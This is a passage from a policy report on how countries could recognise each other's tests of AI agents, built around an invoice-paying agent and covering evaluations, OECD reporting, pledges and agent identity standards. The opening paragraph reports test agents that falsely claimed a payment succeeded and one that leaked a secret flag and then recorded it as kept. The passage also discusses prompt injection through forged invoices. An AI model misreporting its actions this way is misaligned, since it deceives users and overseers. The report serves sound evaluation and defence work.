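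The failures would worry a buyer of the invoice agent. One agent clicked the "Pay" button for flights, claimed to see a message confirming payment although the page had not changed, and added the flights to the user's calendar. An invoice agent that made this mistake would tell a supplier that the money was on its way. Another agent correctly noted that it mustn't tell a customer about an internal risk flag, told the customer anyway, and then recorded that it had kept the flag secret. In a delivery scenario where a pushy customer asked for supplier details, two models met every correctness criterion in all of Singapore's runs, but none of those runs was fully safe.

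Scoring improved between the rounds. In January, people who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with the model judge on 82% of the safety verdicts at both institutes. In June, they agreed with it on 99.3% of all criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. The models and tasks had also changed, so better criteria may not explain all of the improvement, but a criterion like "no API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to check than whether an agent was careful with secrets. The shared judge is a limitation because any consistent mistake it makes would appear in both countries' results and look like agreement.

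### A protocol that would make the scores comparable

For the invoice agent, a common protocol would have to specify the agent's exact version, its instructions, and the settings of the underlying model. Every institute would use the same simulated bank, supplier records and invoices, including German invoices checked by a native speaker. The protocol would also set one limit on steps and define how to score a run that reaches it. Counting such a run as a failure would be sensible here, since a customer whose agent never finishes still has an unpaid bill.

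Under the protocol, testers would also have to report an agent's safety separately from its competence. For each forged invoice, the tester would record whether the agent read it, whether it tried to pay and where the money went. The tester can get the last of these from the payment software's log, without a model judge. Where a model judge is necessary, people should check a set share of its verdicts in every language, and the institute should publish how often they disagreed with the judge.

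Institutes would then need to check that the protocol gives them consistent results. Laboratories that test ordinary goods do this by each testing the same sample and comparing their measurements. For agents that process invoices, the sample would be a reference agent with known faults, such as one that pays 5% of duplicate invoices. If Singapore measured 5% and Germany measured 12%, they would need to investigate the difference before either relied on the other's tests.

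Too much uniformity can make joint tests less reliable. Baek and colleagues kept the differences between their systems so that they could see which failures appeared in both. If the two institutes had shared one system, a fault in it could have distorted both sets of results. A fixed test can also leak to developers, who may train agents to pass it. A protocol could address most of these problems by fixing the procedure while regularly replacing the invoices and keeping them private. Occasional tests in a separately built system would still be a worthwhile check on the protocol itself.

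In February 2026, the network's members endorsed the principle that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and they left open how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. An agent is such a system, so this last question is the one the invoice firm most needs answered.

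Their first joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It tells evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models, but allows different prompts if the aim is to find the most each model can do. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on systems and the interpretation of results, and refers readers to other publications for agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published network exercise since the 2025 exercise on agents.

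### Before one country could accept another's test

Singapore and Korea have come close to level 3 (comparable evidence) on the four-level scale for their 12 scenarios, because testers in both countries used the same tasks and criteria. Still, a reader who sees 58% in one report and 35% in the other can't tell which figure describes the agent. If the Singapore institute tested the invoice agent and sent its report to Berlin, the two countries would have even less shared experience to draw on, since the EU's AI Office ran only cybersecurity tests in 2025.

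A fixed protocol would narrow the gap, but the German authorities would also need to know how often the test is wrong. Ten runs per scenario are too few to establish that an agent is reliable. In one of Singapore's scenarios, on welcoming new employees, Model B had ten perfect runs out of ten at both institutes, but 20 successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 14%. To show that an agent pays the wrong account less than once in 1,000 invoices, a tester would need about 3,000 representative invoices without a wrong payment. Testing that many is practical with a simulated bank, although it would take much longer if people had to read every record.

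The test results would also have to apply to the product the customer buys. The institutes tested models inside agents they built themselves, not companies' finished products. They also withheld the models' names, which is reasonable for research that isn't meant to rank anyone, but a customer can't look up a result for "Model B". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. For a purchasing decision, that has to include the product's name and version.

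Versions are harder to manage than names, because the developer can update the rented model at any time. The invoice firm could pay for access to a fixed version, if the developer offers one, and promise to repeat the test before switching to another. It would also have to keep the agent's instructions, tools and payment limits unchanged, or agree with the customer on which changes are too small to matter. None of the joint exercises has examined how much an agent can change before its old score stops being useful.

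Finally, someone would have to be allowed to act on the result. A private customer can already rely on the result for a single sale, but a German authority would need a legal basis and probably proof that the foreign tester was accredited for this kind of work. The network's exercises provide neither, so even identical scores from Singapore and Germany for the invoice agent would not have required any public authority in either country to waive a check.

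## Common company reports and international pledges

Governments have agreed more easily on questions for companies and statements of principle than on tests. Since 2025, companies in several countries have answered a common questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and in 2026 it began to cover agents. Political leaders have also signed or proposed pledges on advanced AI. A careful customer can learn something from the company reports, but neither the reports nor the pledges require a government to accept another country's assessment.

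### How the Hiroshima reports work

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan. The process produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, for a way to track what companies were doing to follow the code. The OECD designed a voluntary questionnaire and publishes the answers. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, OECD, 2026) lists the questionnaire's seven themes, which include risk evaluation, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI content.

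According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, developers, providers and deployers of advanced AI can all take part, so the invoice firm could file a report even though it rents its model. The 25 reports that the OECD published in 2025 varied in length. The annex to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) shows that Amazon's ran to 23 pages, Hitachi's to 18, and that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, to 10.

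The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, mainly to attract smaller firms. It includes direct questions about the risks of agents and the controls on them. Several questions now pair tick boxes with space for an explanation, so a reader can count how many companies claim a practice and see what each one means by it. For example, two firms might both tick a box for limits on their agents, even though one has a payment cap in its banking software and the other has only told the model to be careful.

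Companies fill in the questionnaire themselves, and nobody outside the company has to confirm the answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that this takes about three to four hours, far less than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. A Brookings review of the first round lists verification and uncertainty about who the reports are for as areas to improve. The two problems are probably connected, because it is hard to decide what to verify before deciding who will rely on it. A customer wants to know about one product, a regulator about legal duties, and another company about good methods it could borrow.

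An unaudited report can still be useful. The customer in Hamburg could copy the firm's published answers into the sales contract, so the firm would be in breach if they were false. The customer could also ask why this year's answer about payment limits differs from last year's.

### What companies report about their agents

Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations reported under version 2.0. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) analyses what these organisations wrote about agents. Twenty-six of the 31 build or deploy agents, ranging from a handful of internal research agents to agentic features in thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 describe specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explain how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime.

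Only eight of the 26 assess the whole system: the model, the agent's tools, the data and memory the agent can access, the systems it connects to, and the work it is part of. One of the eight is a micro-enterprise that asks of each AI tool "what it could do without human action", so the method doesn't require a large staff.

For example, an assessment of the invoice agent's model alone might find that it follows hidden instructions in 2% of forged invoices. Whether that is tolerable depends on facts outside the model, such as whether the agent can change a supplier's bank details and whether the payment software holds large transfers for approval. The same rate could mean that a clerk occasionally has to delete a wrong draft or that the company regularly loses money.

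The 31 organisations chose to report, and a company with embarrassing answers can stay away, so these figures don't represent the industry. The true share of agent companies with agent-specific practices is probably lower than 20 in 26, and a margin of error wouldn't correct for that. The figure of eight in 26 is more informative, because if so few of the companies that volunteered describe a whole-system assessment, it is unlikely to be common among those that didn't. However, a company may assess the whole system and not mention it in a questionnaire that takes an afternoon, and a bank with strict controls and no interest in publicity would also be missing from the sample.

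The OECD's separate interview study, *Agentic AI in organisations*, by Hickok, Iida and colleagues, covers limits on autonomy and human oversight. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of the 25 organisations interviewed had deployed an agent with unlimited autonomy. They usually set the scope of an agent's tasks in advance and had a person approve irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting data.

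That is close to what the national guidelines recommend, which is encouraging, but the finding on autonomy is weak evidence because few managers would tell an OECD interviewer that they put no limits on their agent. Hickok, Iida and colleagues contacted 74 organisations and interviewed 25, nine of them Japanese, and they measured nothing themselves. The interviews are more convincing on what the organisations lack, because they gain nothing by admitting it. The organisations reported too few tools for evaluating agents, worries about prompt injection, weaker performance in languages other than English, and uncertainty about who is responsible when several organisations are involved.

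### The overlap with EU rules, and its direction

A company that has prepared documents for the EU might hope to reuse them in its Hiroshima report. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, OECD, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules.

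The second percentage applies only to the first group, so about 46% of all questions (0.80 × 0.58) align strongly or partly with the EU rules. Another 34% concern something the EU also regulates but match less closely, and the remaining 20% fall outside the EU rules. Ségerie and Salter describe this as "substantial overlap", which is fair for the subjects covered but overstates how closely the content matches.

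The 58% also combines strong and partial alignment. A company could probably paste in text from its EU file where the match is strong, but where it is partial, someone would have to work out what is missing and write it. The share of questions that an EU document would fully answer could therefore be anything up to 46%.

The direction of the comparison matters, as it does with Singapore's crosswalks to the NIST framework. CeSIA started from the Hiroshima questions, so its figures apply to a company that has done its EU work and now wants to file a Hiroshima report, which is the use Ségerie and Salter recommend for the mapping. A company that has filed a Hiroshima report has not necessarily met 46% of its EU obligations, because the EU rules may contain many duties that no Hiroshima question covers. The mapping therefore helps companies reuse work done under binding EU rules in a voluntary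 report. A foreign company that wants to enter the European market would benefit more from the reverse.

The mapping is of little use to the invoice firm. Its agent is probably outside the high-risk uses, and the firm doesn't develop the model, so it would have few EU documents to reuse. A French model developer would gain much more, though it would have to remove trade secrets from its documents first, since the Hiroshima reports are public.

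The questionnaire gives companies a shared vocabulary for describing their practices, which is level 1 on the four-level scale. CeSIA's mapping doesn't raise it to level 2 (mapped requirements), because CeSIA runs neither framework. The OECD hosts Ségerie and Salter's article with a disclaimer that the opinions are theirs alone.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting where the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was agreed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but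 omitted Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra countries but not the missing company.

The published texts also differ. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version has the same sentence without the word "verification".

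The declaration covers frontier models, the most advanced ones, rather than finished agents, although it mentions risks from "growing autonomy". The table shows that its main promises would change little for a government that receives a foreign test result.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | What a government would have to accept from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | To establish a common framework and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Nothing, though foreign results would be easier to read |
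| Safety standards | To comply with standards that national authorities establish or recognise | Nothing, because each authority decides which standards to recognise |
| Outside testing | Developers will support it where appropriate and in proportion to the risk | Nothing, and the text doesn't define a qualified evaluator |
| Serious incidents | To recognise the value of sharing information and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | At most, a warning |

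The row on safety standards comes closest to mutual recognition. Under its wording, a Dutch authority could recognise a French safety standard and tell developers to follow it, but it could also recognise none. Recognising a standard also does not by itself mean accepting a French laboratory's finding that a model meets it.

The promise on outside testing has a second qualification, that testing should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already gives a few chosen evaluators access could reasonably claim to comply without changing anything. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is firmer, because developers commit to it outright for operations within their control, including training and internal use.

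CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. This is hard to dispute, since the text has no deadlines and the signatories have not agreed on a level of risk at which a developer would have to stop. Its defenders can point out that the signatories at least recognise that existing networks, including the international testing network that ran the agent exercise, can help make evaluation results more comparable. But only four of that network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) have signed, even according to the longer Dutch list.

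According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Germany and Singapore are on neither list. The invoice firm's home government and those of its three foreign markets are therefore all outside the declaration.

The companies' promises could still benefit customers in those markets. If the firm rents its model from OpenAI, its German customer can look up what OpenAI has disclosed about the model's limitations and known risks, whether or not Germany signs. This information would be useful background for the firm's own risk assessment, but the customer could not learn from it whether the agent checks a changed account number before paying.

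LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026) that Google signed a different pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, in December 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. LaCasse adds that the Ditchley Foundation drafted the ten principles for developing AI after a meeting with King Charles III. Since these are promises by developers, they give a regulator no reason to waive a check either.

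### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The Manchester Compact would have to bring in governments that stayed out of the Paris Call. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November 2026 and wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. Burnham sets out four "guardrails" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

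No country has yet agreed to the compact, so it does not oblige any government to accept anything. The guardrail on independent experts is relevant to mutual recognition, but it does not specify who would appoint the experts or whether a check in one country would count in another. If every G20 member insisted on its own experts, a developer could satisfy the guardrail separately in each country without any government relying on another's work.

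The G20 is more useful to the invoice firm than the Paris Call in one respect, because the United States, China, Germany and the EU are all members. Singapore isn't a member, though it often attends as a guest. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member can hold out for weaker wording. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

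Britain also has no AI statute to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation at home. Waiting avoids passing a British law that later clashes with the international agreement, but until Britain legislates, other countries have no British legal assessment of AI agents to recognise.

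The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Those standards would help with the invoice agent only if they covered finished products as well as frontier models and specified which testers are competent to apply them. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This might matter sooner than the compact, because a government with no testers of its own could rely on a British evaluation of a model without waiting for the G20.

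## Agent identity: open internet protocols and China's national identity code

When the invoice agent contacts the bank in Frankfurt, the bank's software has perhaps a second to establish which agent is calling, for whom, what that person allowed it to do, and who is responsible for any mistake. It can't consult a company report or a declaration of principles in that time. American agencies and companies are adapting the protocols that already handle website logins, which let any organisation issue identities to its own agents, while China has published national standards and begun to issue identity codes. Engineers could probably connect the two systems, but a German bank would still have to decide whether to trust a Chinese issuer.

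### Why the agent shouldn't borrow a clerk's login

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it a person's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability, especially for financial transactions. In *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, Darinor (2026) describes an agent that follows instructions on a web page and exports a customer list at 2 a.m. The company's security log records this as an ordinary export by an employee.

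If the invoice agent in the Hamburg case had used a clerk's login, the bank's records would show that the clerk had paid the thief. A dishonest clerk could also steal the money and blame the agent. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a separate identity for the agent and a reliable link between that identity and the clerk.

One identity may not cover everything the agent does. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent can alternate between working independently and acting for a user. The invoice agent might search for duplicate bills every night on the firm's standing instructions, then pay one in the morning because a clerk approved it. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that an agent may act for several people or organisations in a single task, as the invoice agent would if it paid bills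 for two subsidiaries in one run.

Within a single company, the IT department can solve this because it controls the staff accounts, the agents and the payment software. The Frankfurt bank controls none of them, and the agent registries that Singapore and the six security agencies recommend are internal to each organisation.

### NIST starts from existing standards

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched on 17 February 2026, includes research on agent identity. Twelve days earlier, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, had opened the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* for comment. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want to find out how far companies can get with the standards they already use, and they propose no new protocol. Three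 of these standards matter most for the invoice agent.

OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. For example, a clerk who wants an AI agent to read unpaid invoices logs in to the accounting software and approves a request for that access. The software's authorisation server then issues a token, a short piece of data that the agent sends with each request. The token might let the agent read invoices but not change them, and might expire after an hour.

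OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to establish who the person is. After the clerk logs in, the customer's login service issues a signed statement that identifies the clerk, the login service itself and the program meant to receive the statement. Websites commonly use OpenID Connect to let people log in with an account from another site.

SPIFFE gives identities to programs. A server first checks facts about the running program, such as which machine it is on, then issues it a short-lived cryptographic document that it can show to other programs. This would help the bank distinguish the firm's real agent from a thief's imitation. It wouldn't help if a forged invoice had tricked the real agent, because that agent would still have a valid identity.

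Booth and colleagues also list the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents find and use outside tools, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. MCP already relies on OAuth for authorisation, which is a good practical reason to build on OAuth, since a company that refused to use it would have trouble connecting its agent to most outside tools.

However, the concept paper leaves out the invoice firm's hardest problem. The project concentrates on agents inside enterprises, where the company has more control, and initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources. To the bank, an agent from an unknown firm in Singapore falls into that excluded group. Booth and colleagues say they could cover public-facing agents later. That order is sensible, but for now an American company could follow the resulting guidance perfectly and still not know what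 to do with a foreign agent.

### One payment, followed from the clerk to the bank

Suppose a clerk in Hamburg approves a €3,200 invoice. The invoice agent passes the payment to a sub-agent that the Singapore firm built to deal with banks, and the sub-agent contacts the bank in Frankfurt.

OAuth token exchange, a 2020 internet standard, lets the bank see both the clerk and the agent. The agent presents the clerk's token and its own credential to an authorisation server, which issues a new token. The new token's "sub" field identifies the clerk, and its "act" field identifies the agent acting for the clerk. If the firm passed on the clerk's original token instead, the bank would see only the clerk. Darinor notes that most agent builders have never heard of the standard.

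| Step | Credential | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk logs in | OpenID Connect identity token | The customer's login service recognised the clerk | Whether the clerk may approve payments |
| The clerk authorises the invoice agent | OAuth access token | The agent may submit payments within stated limits | Whether the program holding the token is the right one |
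| The invoice agent identifies itself | SPIFFE identity document | The program matches one that the firm registered | For whom it is acting, and whether an invoice has misled it |
| The invoice agent brings in the sub-agent | Exchanged token with the clerk under "sub" and the sub-agent under "act" | An authorisation server let the sub-agent act for the clerk | Whether the invoice agent was entitled to pass on this much authority |
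| The sub-agent contacts the bank | The exchanged token, or a new one from the bank | Nothing, until the bank decides to trust the issuer | Who pays if the issuer was wrong |

The chain of delegation becomes less useful for access decisions once a sub-agent is involved. Token exchange can record earlier agents by nesting their names inside the "act" field, so the bank could see that the invoice agent gave the sub-agent the job. But under the standard, these earlier names are for information only, and a service must not base access decisions on them. The bank would therefore have to judge the request by the clerk and the sub-agent.

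Each additional agent makes this worse. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can handle one party acting for another, but that identity, accountability and the limits on authority can fragment when agent A delegates to B and B calls C. Suppose the clerk allowed one payment of up to €5,000. The invoice agent should pass on permission for only one €3,200 payment, but the standard leaves the new token's limits to the authorisation server. A carelessly configured server could give the sub-agent the full €5,000, or permission to make several payments.

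The chain breaks more completely between organisations. The Singapore firm's server signed the exchanged token, and the bank has never dealt with that server. NIST mentions one emerging standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, that lets a program use a login from one application to get a token for another. Both applications must trust the same login provider, which is normal for two programs used by one company but unlikely for a Hamburg manufacturer and its bank.

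Cancelling an approval is also awkward, because many services verify a token's signature themselves without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. If the clerk withdraws approval at 10:00 and the sub-agent's token runs until 10:10, the payment could still go through at 10:05. The bank could check with the issuer before each payment. It would then depend on a server in Singapore being online, but that is probably worth the trouble for a large transfer.

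### Tokens that would have helped against the thief

Every credential in the table could be valid and the money could still go to the thief. The clerk did log in, the agent did belong to the firm, and the server did approve the sub-agent. An investigator could use good identity records to find out whose authority the agent used, but the records wouldn't have stopped the payment.

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests could limit the agent's permission more tightly. An ordinary OAuth token often contains a broad permission such as "make payments", but the extension lets it specify the amount and recipient's account for a single payment. If the clerk had approved €3,200 to the supplier's usual account, the bank could reject a request to pay the same sum into another one. This works only if the approved account number came from a trustworthy source. If the agent copied it from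 the forged invoice and the clerk approved it without checking, the token would authorise payment to the thief's account.

NIST warns in its post that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex, as they already do when attackers flood them with login notifications. Asking the clerk to approve every hop would therefore make the delegation chain look stronger but the clerk's consent less meaningful.

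Stolen tokens are an easier problem. An ordinary "bearer" token works for whoever has it, so a thief who finds one in a log file can use it. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a secret key, so the thief would need both. Another proposal, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents and ensure that each step narrows it. According to Darinor, nobody enforces delegation chains yet.

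South and colleagues warn that agents that operate a web browser bypass authorisation controls designed for APIs. If the invoice agent opens the bank's website, types in the clerk's password and clicks "Pay", the bank doesn't receive a token, an agent name or a chain.

### More than 600 responses, and no finished guide

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk in November (Galluzzo, 2026). That shows a great deal of interest, but not how far the respondents agreed. NIST's questions were basic, which suggests that standards bodies had not yet settled them. It asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action.

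NIST has since published partial answers. The August post drew on the comments and listed practices to avoid, including shared passwords and permanent keys. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth's design tenets followed in October. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has also released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines.

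The centre still plans to demonstrate agent identity in its laboratories and eventually produce a practice guide with example systems. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the American government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

People sometimes confuse these responses with the answers to a separate request from CAISI, NIST's AI centre, about agent security in general. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of those answers, describes wide support for unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. It also reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The respondents included Okta and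 Cloudflare, which sell identity and security services, so their support for agent credentials isn't surprising, though they may still be right.

### OpenID and FIDO

The protocols come mostly from industry bodies. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the paper by South and colleagues in October 2025. The paper's main advice was to give agents delegated authority instead of letting them impersonate users. The foundation's AuthZEN specification also provides a common way to check with a separate policy system whether a request is allowed. The Hamburg customer could use such a system to apply the same payment limit to its human staff and the invoice agent.

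In its response to CAISI's request, the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that users and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems, but the systems in use are still maturing. OAuth does not yet solve the problem because much of the software that would have to issue and read two-name tokens doesn't do so, although the standards for them have existed for six years.

The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which let a person log in with a device and a fingerprint or PIN, with no password to steal. Its members are considering how to issue agents with authenticators tied to a user's identity. A bank could then recognise an agent as the user's and still distinguish it from the user. NIST's post describes the work as in its early phases.

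FIDO's work would help most with consumers. A company can order its staff to use the approved system, but a person who wants an agent to buy train tickets will probably paste in a password if that takes less effort. NIST accepts that the secure method also has to be easy to use.

### China's seven standards

China has already published standards. Its market regulator announced the series *Artificial Intelligence: Agent Interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026) on 26 June 2026. The seven parts cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction between agents, and tool calls, according to the state news agency's report *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026).

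The parts of the Chinese series cover successive stages of a single task. Suppose the Chinese customer's purchasing agent needs another agent to check an invoice. It would search for agents whose descriptions include invoice checking, confirm the identity of the one it found, exchange messages with it and let it call the accounting software. NIST's identity project covers only some of these stages, so the Chinese series is a broader design than just an alternative to OAuth.

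The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry, led the drafting. More than 30 organisations took part, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and the software company Inspur, according to 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. The article reports that 27 organisations had joined a first group of pilot users in December 2025, half a year before the announcement. It counts eight standards but lists only the same seven subjects that other sources list.

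The "Z" in GB/Z 185 marks it as a guidance document. China's mandatory national standards have the prefix GB, and its recommended ones have GB/T. A company therefore does not break the law merely by ignoring GB/Z 185. Cao relays the state broadcaster's description of a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all AI agents, but this is an ambition, and the standard does not make it a legal requirement.

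In practice, the codes may not stay optional for everyone. The government's May guidelines on agents call for stronger implementation of key national standards, including the interconnection protocols. A state-owned customer could require a code in its purchasing terms, and an authority reviewing an agent in a sensitive sector could ask for one. The invoice firm should ask its Chinese customer about this before signing anything.

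### The first 2,000 codes

By 23 July, China had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries. The business news service Yicai (第一财经) reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) that a ceremony at a Beijing conference marked the first batch. Each code is supposed to be unique and traceable.

Neither 第一财经 nor 赵 gives the code's format or identifies the organisation that issues it. Part 2 covers the format, and PlusStd's catalogue entry, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), describes that part as a standard method of authenticating and distinguishing agents. The issuer matters more to a foreign bank than the format, because a ministry, a standards institute and a private registry would each have different legal duties, and the bank would want to know which one it could hold liable.

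The 2,000 figure is the number of codes issued, not the number of agents that use their codes every day or of services that require one. 第一财经 doesn't report what an applicant had to prove. If a company only had to fill in a form, a code would show that someone had registered an agent under that company's name. It would show much more if an official had checked the company's business licence and the agent's software, but it still wouldn't show that the agent pays invoices correctly.

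China is promoting the series abroad. An English version appeared at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Russian and Arabic versions are planned, and the organisers intend to work with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and other regions on wider adoption. Singapore is an ASEAN member, so the invoice firm could face Chinese identity standards in its home region as well as in China. However, translating the standards does not mean that a regulator in Singapore will accept a Chinese code, and 第一财经 mentions no ASEAN government that has adopted them.

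### Who vouches, what they reveal, and how it ends

| | Open protocols under study at NIST | GB/Z 185-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the agent | Any organisation that runs an identity server, if the receiving service trusts it | An issuer within a unified national system |
| What a service learns | Whatever the issuer puts in the token, from a full delegation chain to a pseudonym | A unique, traceable code, alongside a standard description of the agent |
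| How credentials end | Tokens expire, the issuer removes the agent's account, or services stop trusting the issuer | The series covers identity management, but the launch reports describe no revocation procedure |

Under the open protocols, the Singapore firm can vouch for its own agent, which is convenient for the firm but gives the bank little assurance. A bank that deals with agents from 500 software companies would have to judge 500 issuers, and in practice it would probably rely on a few large identity companies to do this. In its response to CAISI, the domain seller GoDaddy suggests a naming service based on web domains. A bank anywhere can look up a domain, but whoever controls the domain isn't necessarily a company the bank can hold responsible.

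Under a national system, a bank has to decide only whether to trust a single issuer. If that issuer is careful, thousands of agents become easier to identify. If hackers break into it, or officials order it to create a false identity, every code it has issued becomes suspect. When there are many issuers, services can reject a bad one and keep relying on the others.

The proposals for the open protocols differ on what an agent should show to others. The identity company SpruceID wants authorisation policies to be cryptographically signed and portable, so that other systems can verify them independently. An agent that needed more authority would send a person or another authorised agent a request that an auditor could later understand. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human Anchored Intent Bound Delegation for AI Agents* proposes to tie every agent to a real, unique person without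 disclosing anything else about them. The agent would use a different pseudonym with each service.

Pseudonyms suit some uses, such as comparing the published prices of printer paper, where an agent has no need to reveal its owner. But money-laundering rules require a bank to know its customer, so the invoice agent couldn't use a pseudonym there. If the agent instead showed the same permanent, public code to every supplier's system, the suppliers could compare records and work out whom else the Hamburg company buys from. China's emphasis on traceability would help an investigator, though the launch reports don't explain who may trace a code or whether an ordinary service can see the owner's name.

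The open protocols have more published detail on revocation, but the Chinese system may have a simpler chain of command. One national registry could in principle cancel a stolen code everywhere, provided that services check the registry. Under the open protocols, a firm might delete its agent's account while tokens issued earlier keep working until they expire. Under either system, somebody has to decide what happens to a payment already in progress when access is revoked.

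Huawei has worked on both approaches. It helped draft the Chinese series and also took a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the international body that publishes OAuth. *Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described how agents would register, receive identifiers and have a gateway manage their identities. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one expired in May 2026 without the endorsement of an IETF working group.

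Competition continues over whose design spreads. *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank focused on national security, presents NIST's initiative as a way for the United States to shape standards in bodies that Chinese organisations often dominate. It also notes that Alibaba designed its latest products to work with Western agents. Companies that want customers in both markets have a reason to support both systems, whatever their governments prefer.

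### What a gateway would have to carry

Suppose the Chinese customer's purchasing agent asks the Frankfurt bank whether a payment has arrived. The agent has a Chinese identity code, and the bank accepts OAuth tokens. A gateway between them would check the code and issue a token the bank can read.

Besides matching the names, which is the easy part, the gateway would need the Chinese issuer's current keys, a way to learn within minutes that the issuer had cancelled a code, and a rule for what to do when it can't reach the issuer. For payments, that rule should be to refuse. The gateway would have to translate permissions without expanding them, so that an agent allowed to ask about one transfer didn't receive a token for the whole account. It would also have to preserve the delegation chain, because if it replaced the Chinese agent's name with its own, the bank would know only that a gateway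 had called.

Issuers may also differ in how thoroughly they check applicants. A token from a company that inspected a business licence and one from a company that accepted an email address can have the same format and equally valid signatures. The gateway would need a common scale for rating these checks and an agreed list of the personal data it may send across the border.

Even a flawless gateway would only shift the decision about whether to trust the Chinese issuer from the bank to the gateway's operator. The bank would have to trust the operator, because the gateway signs the token that the bank receives. A valid signature from the issuer proves only that the issuer signed the statement, not that the statement is true.

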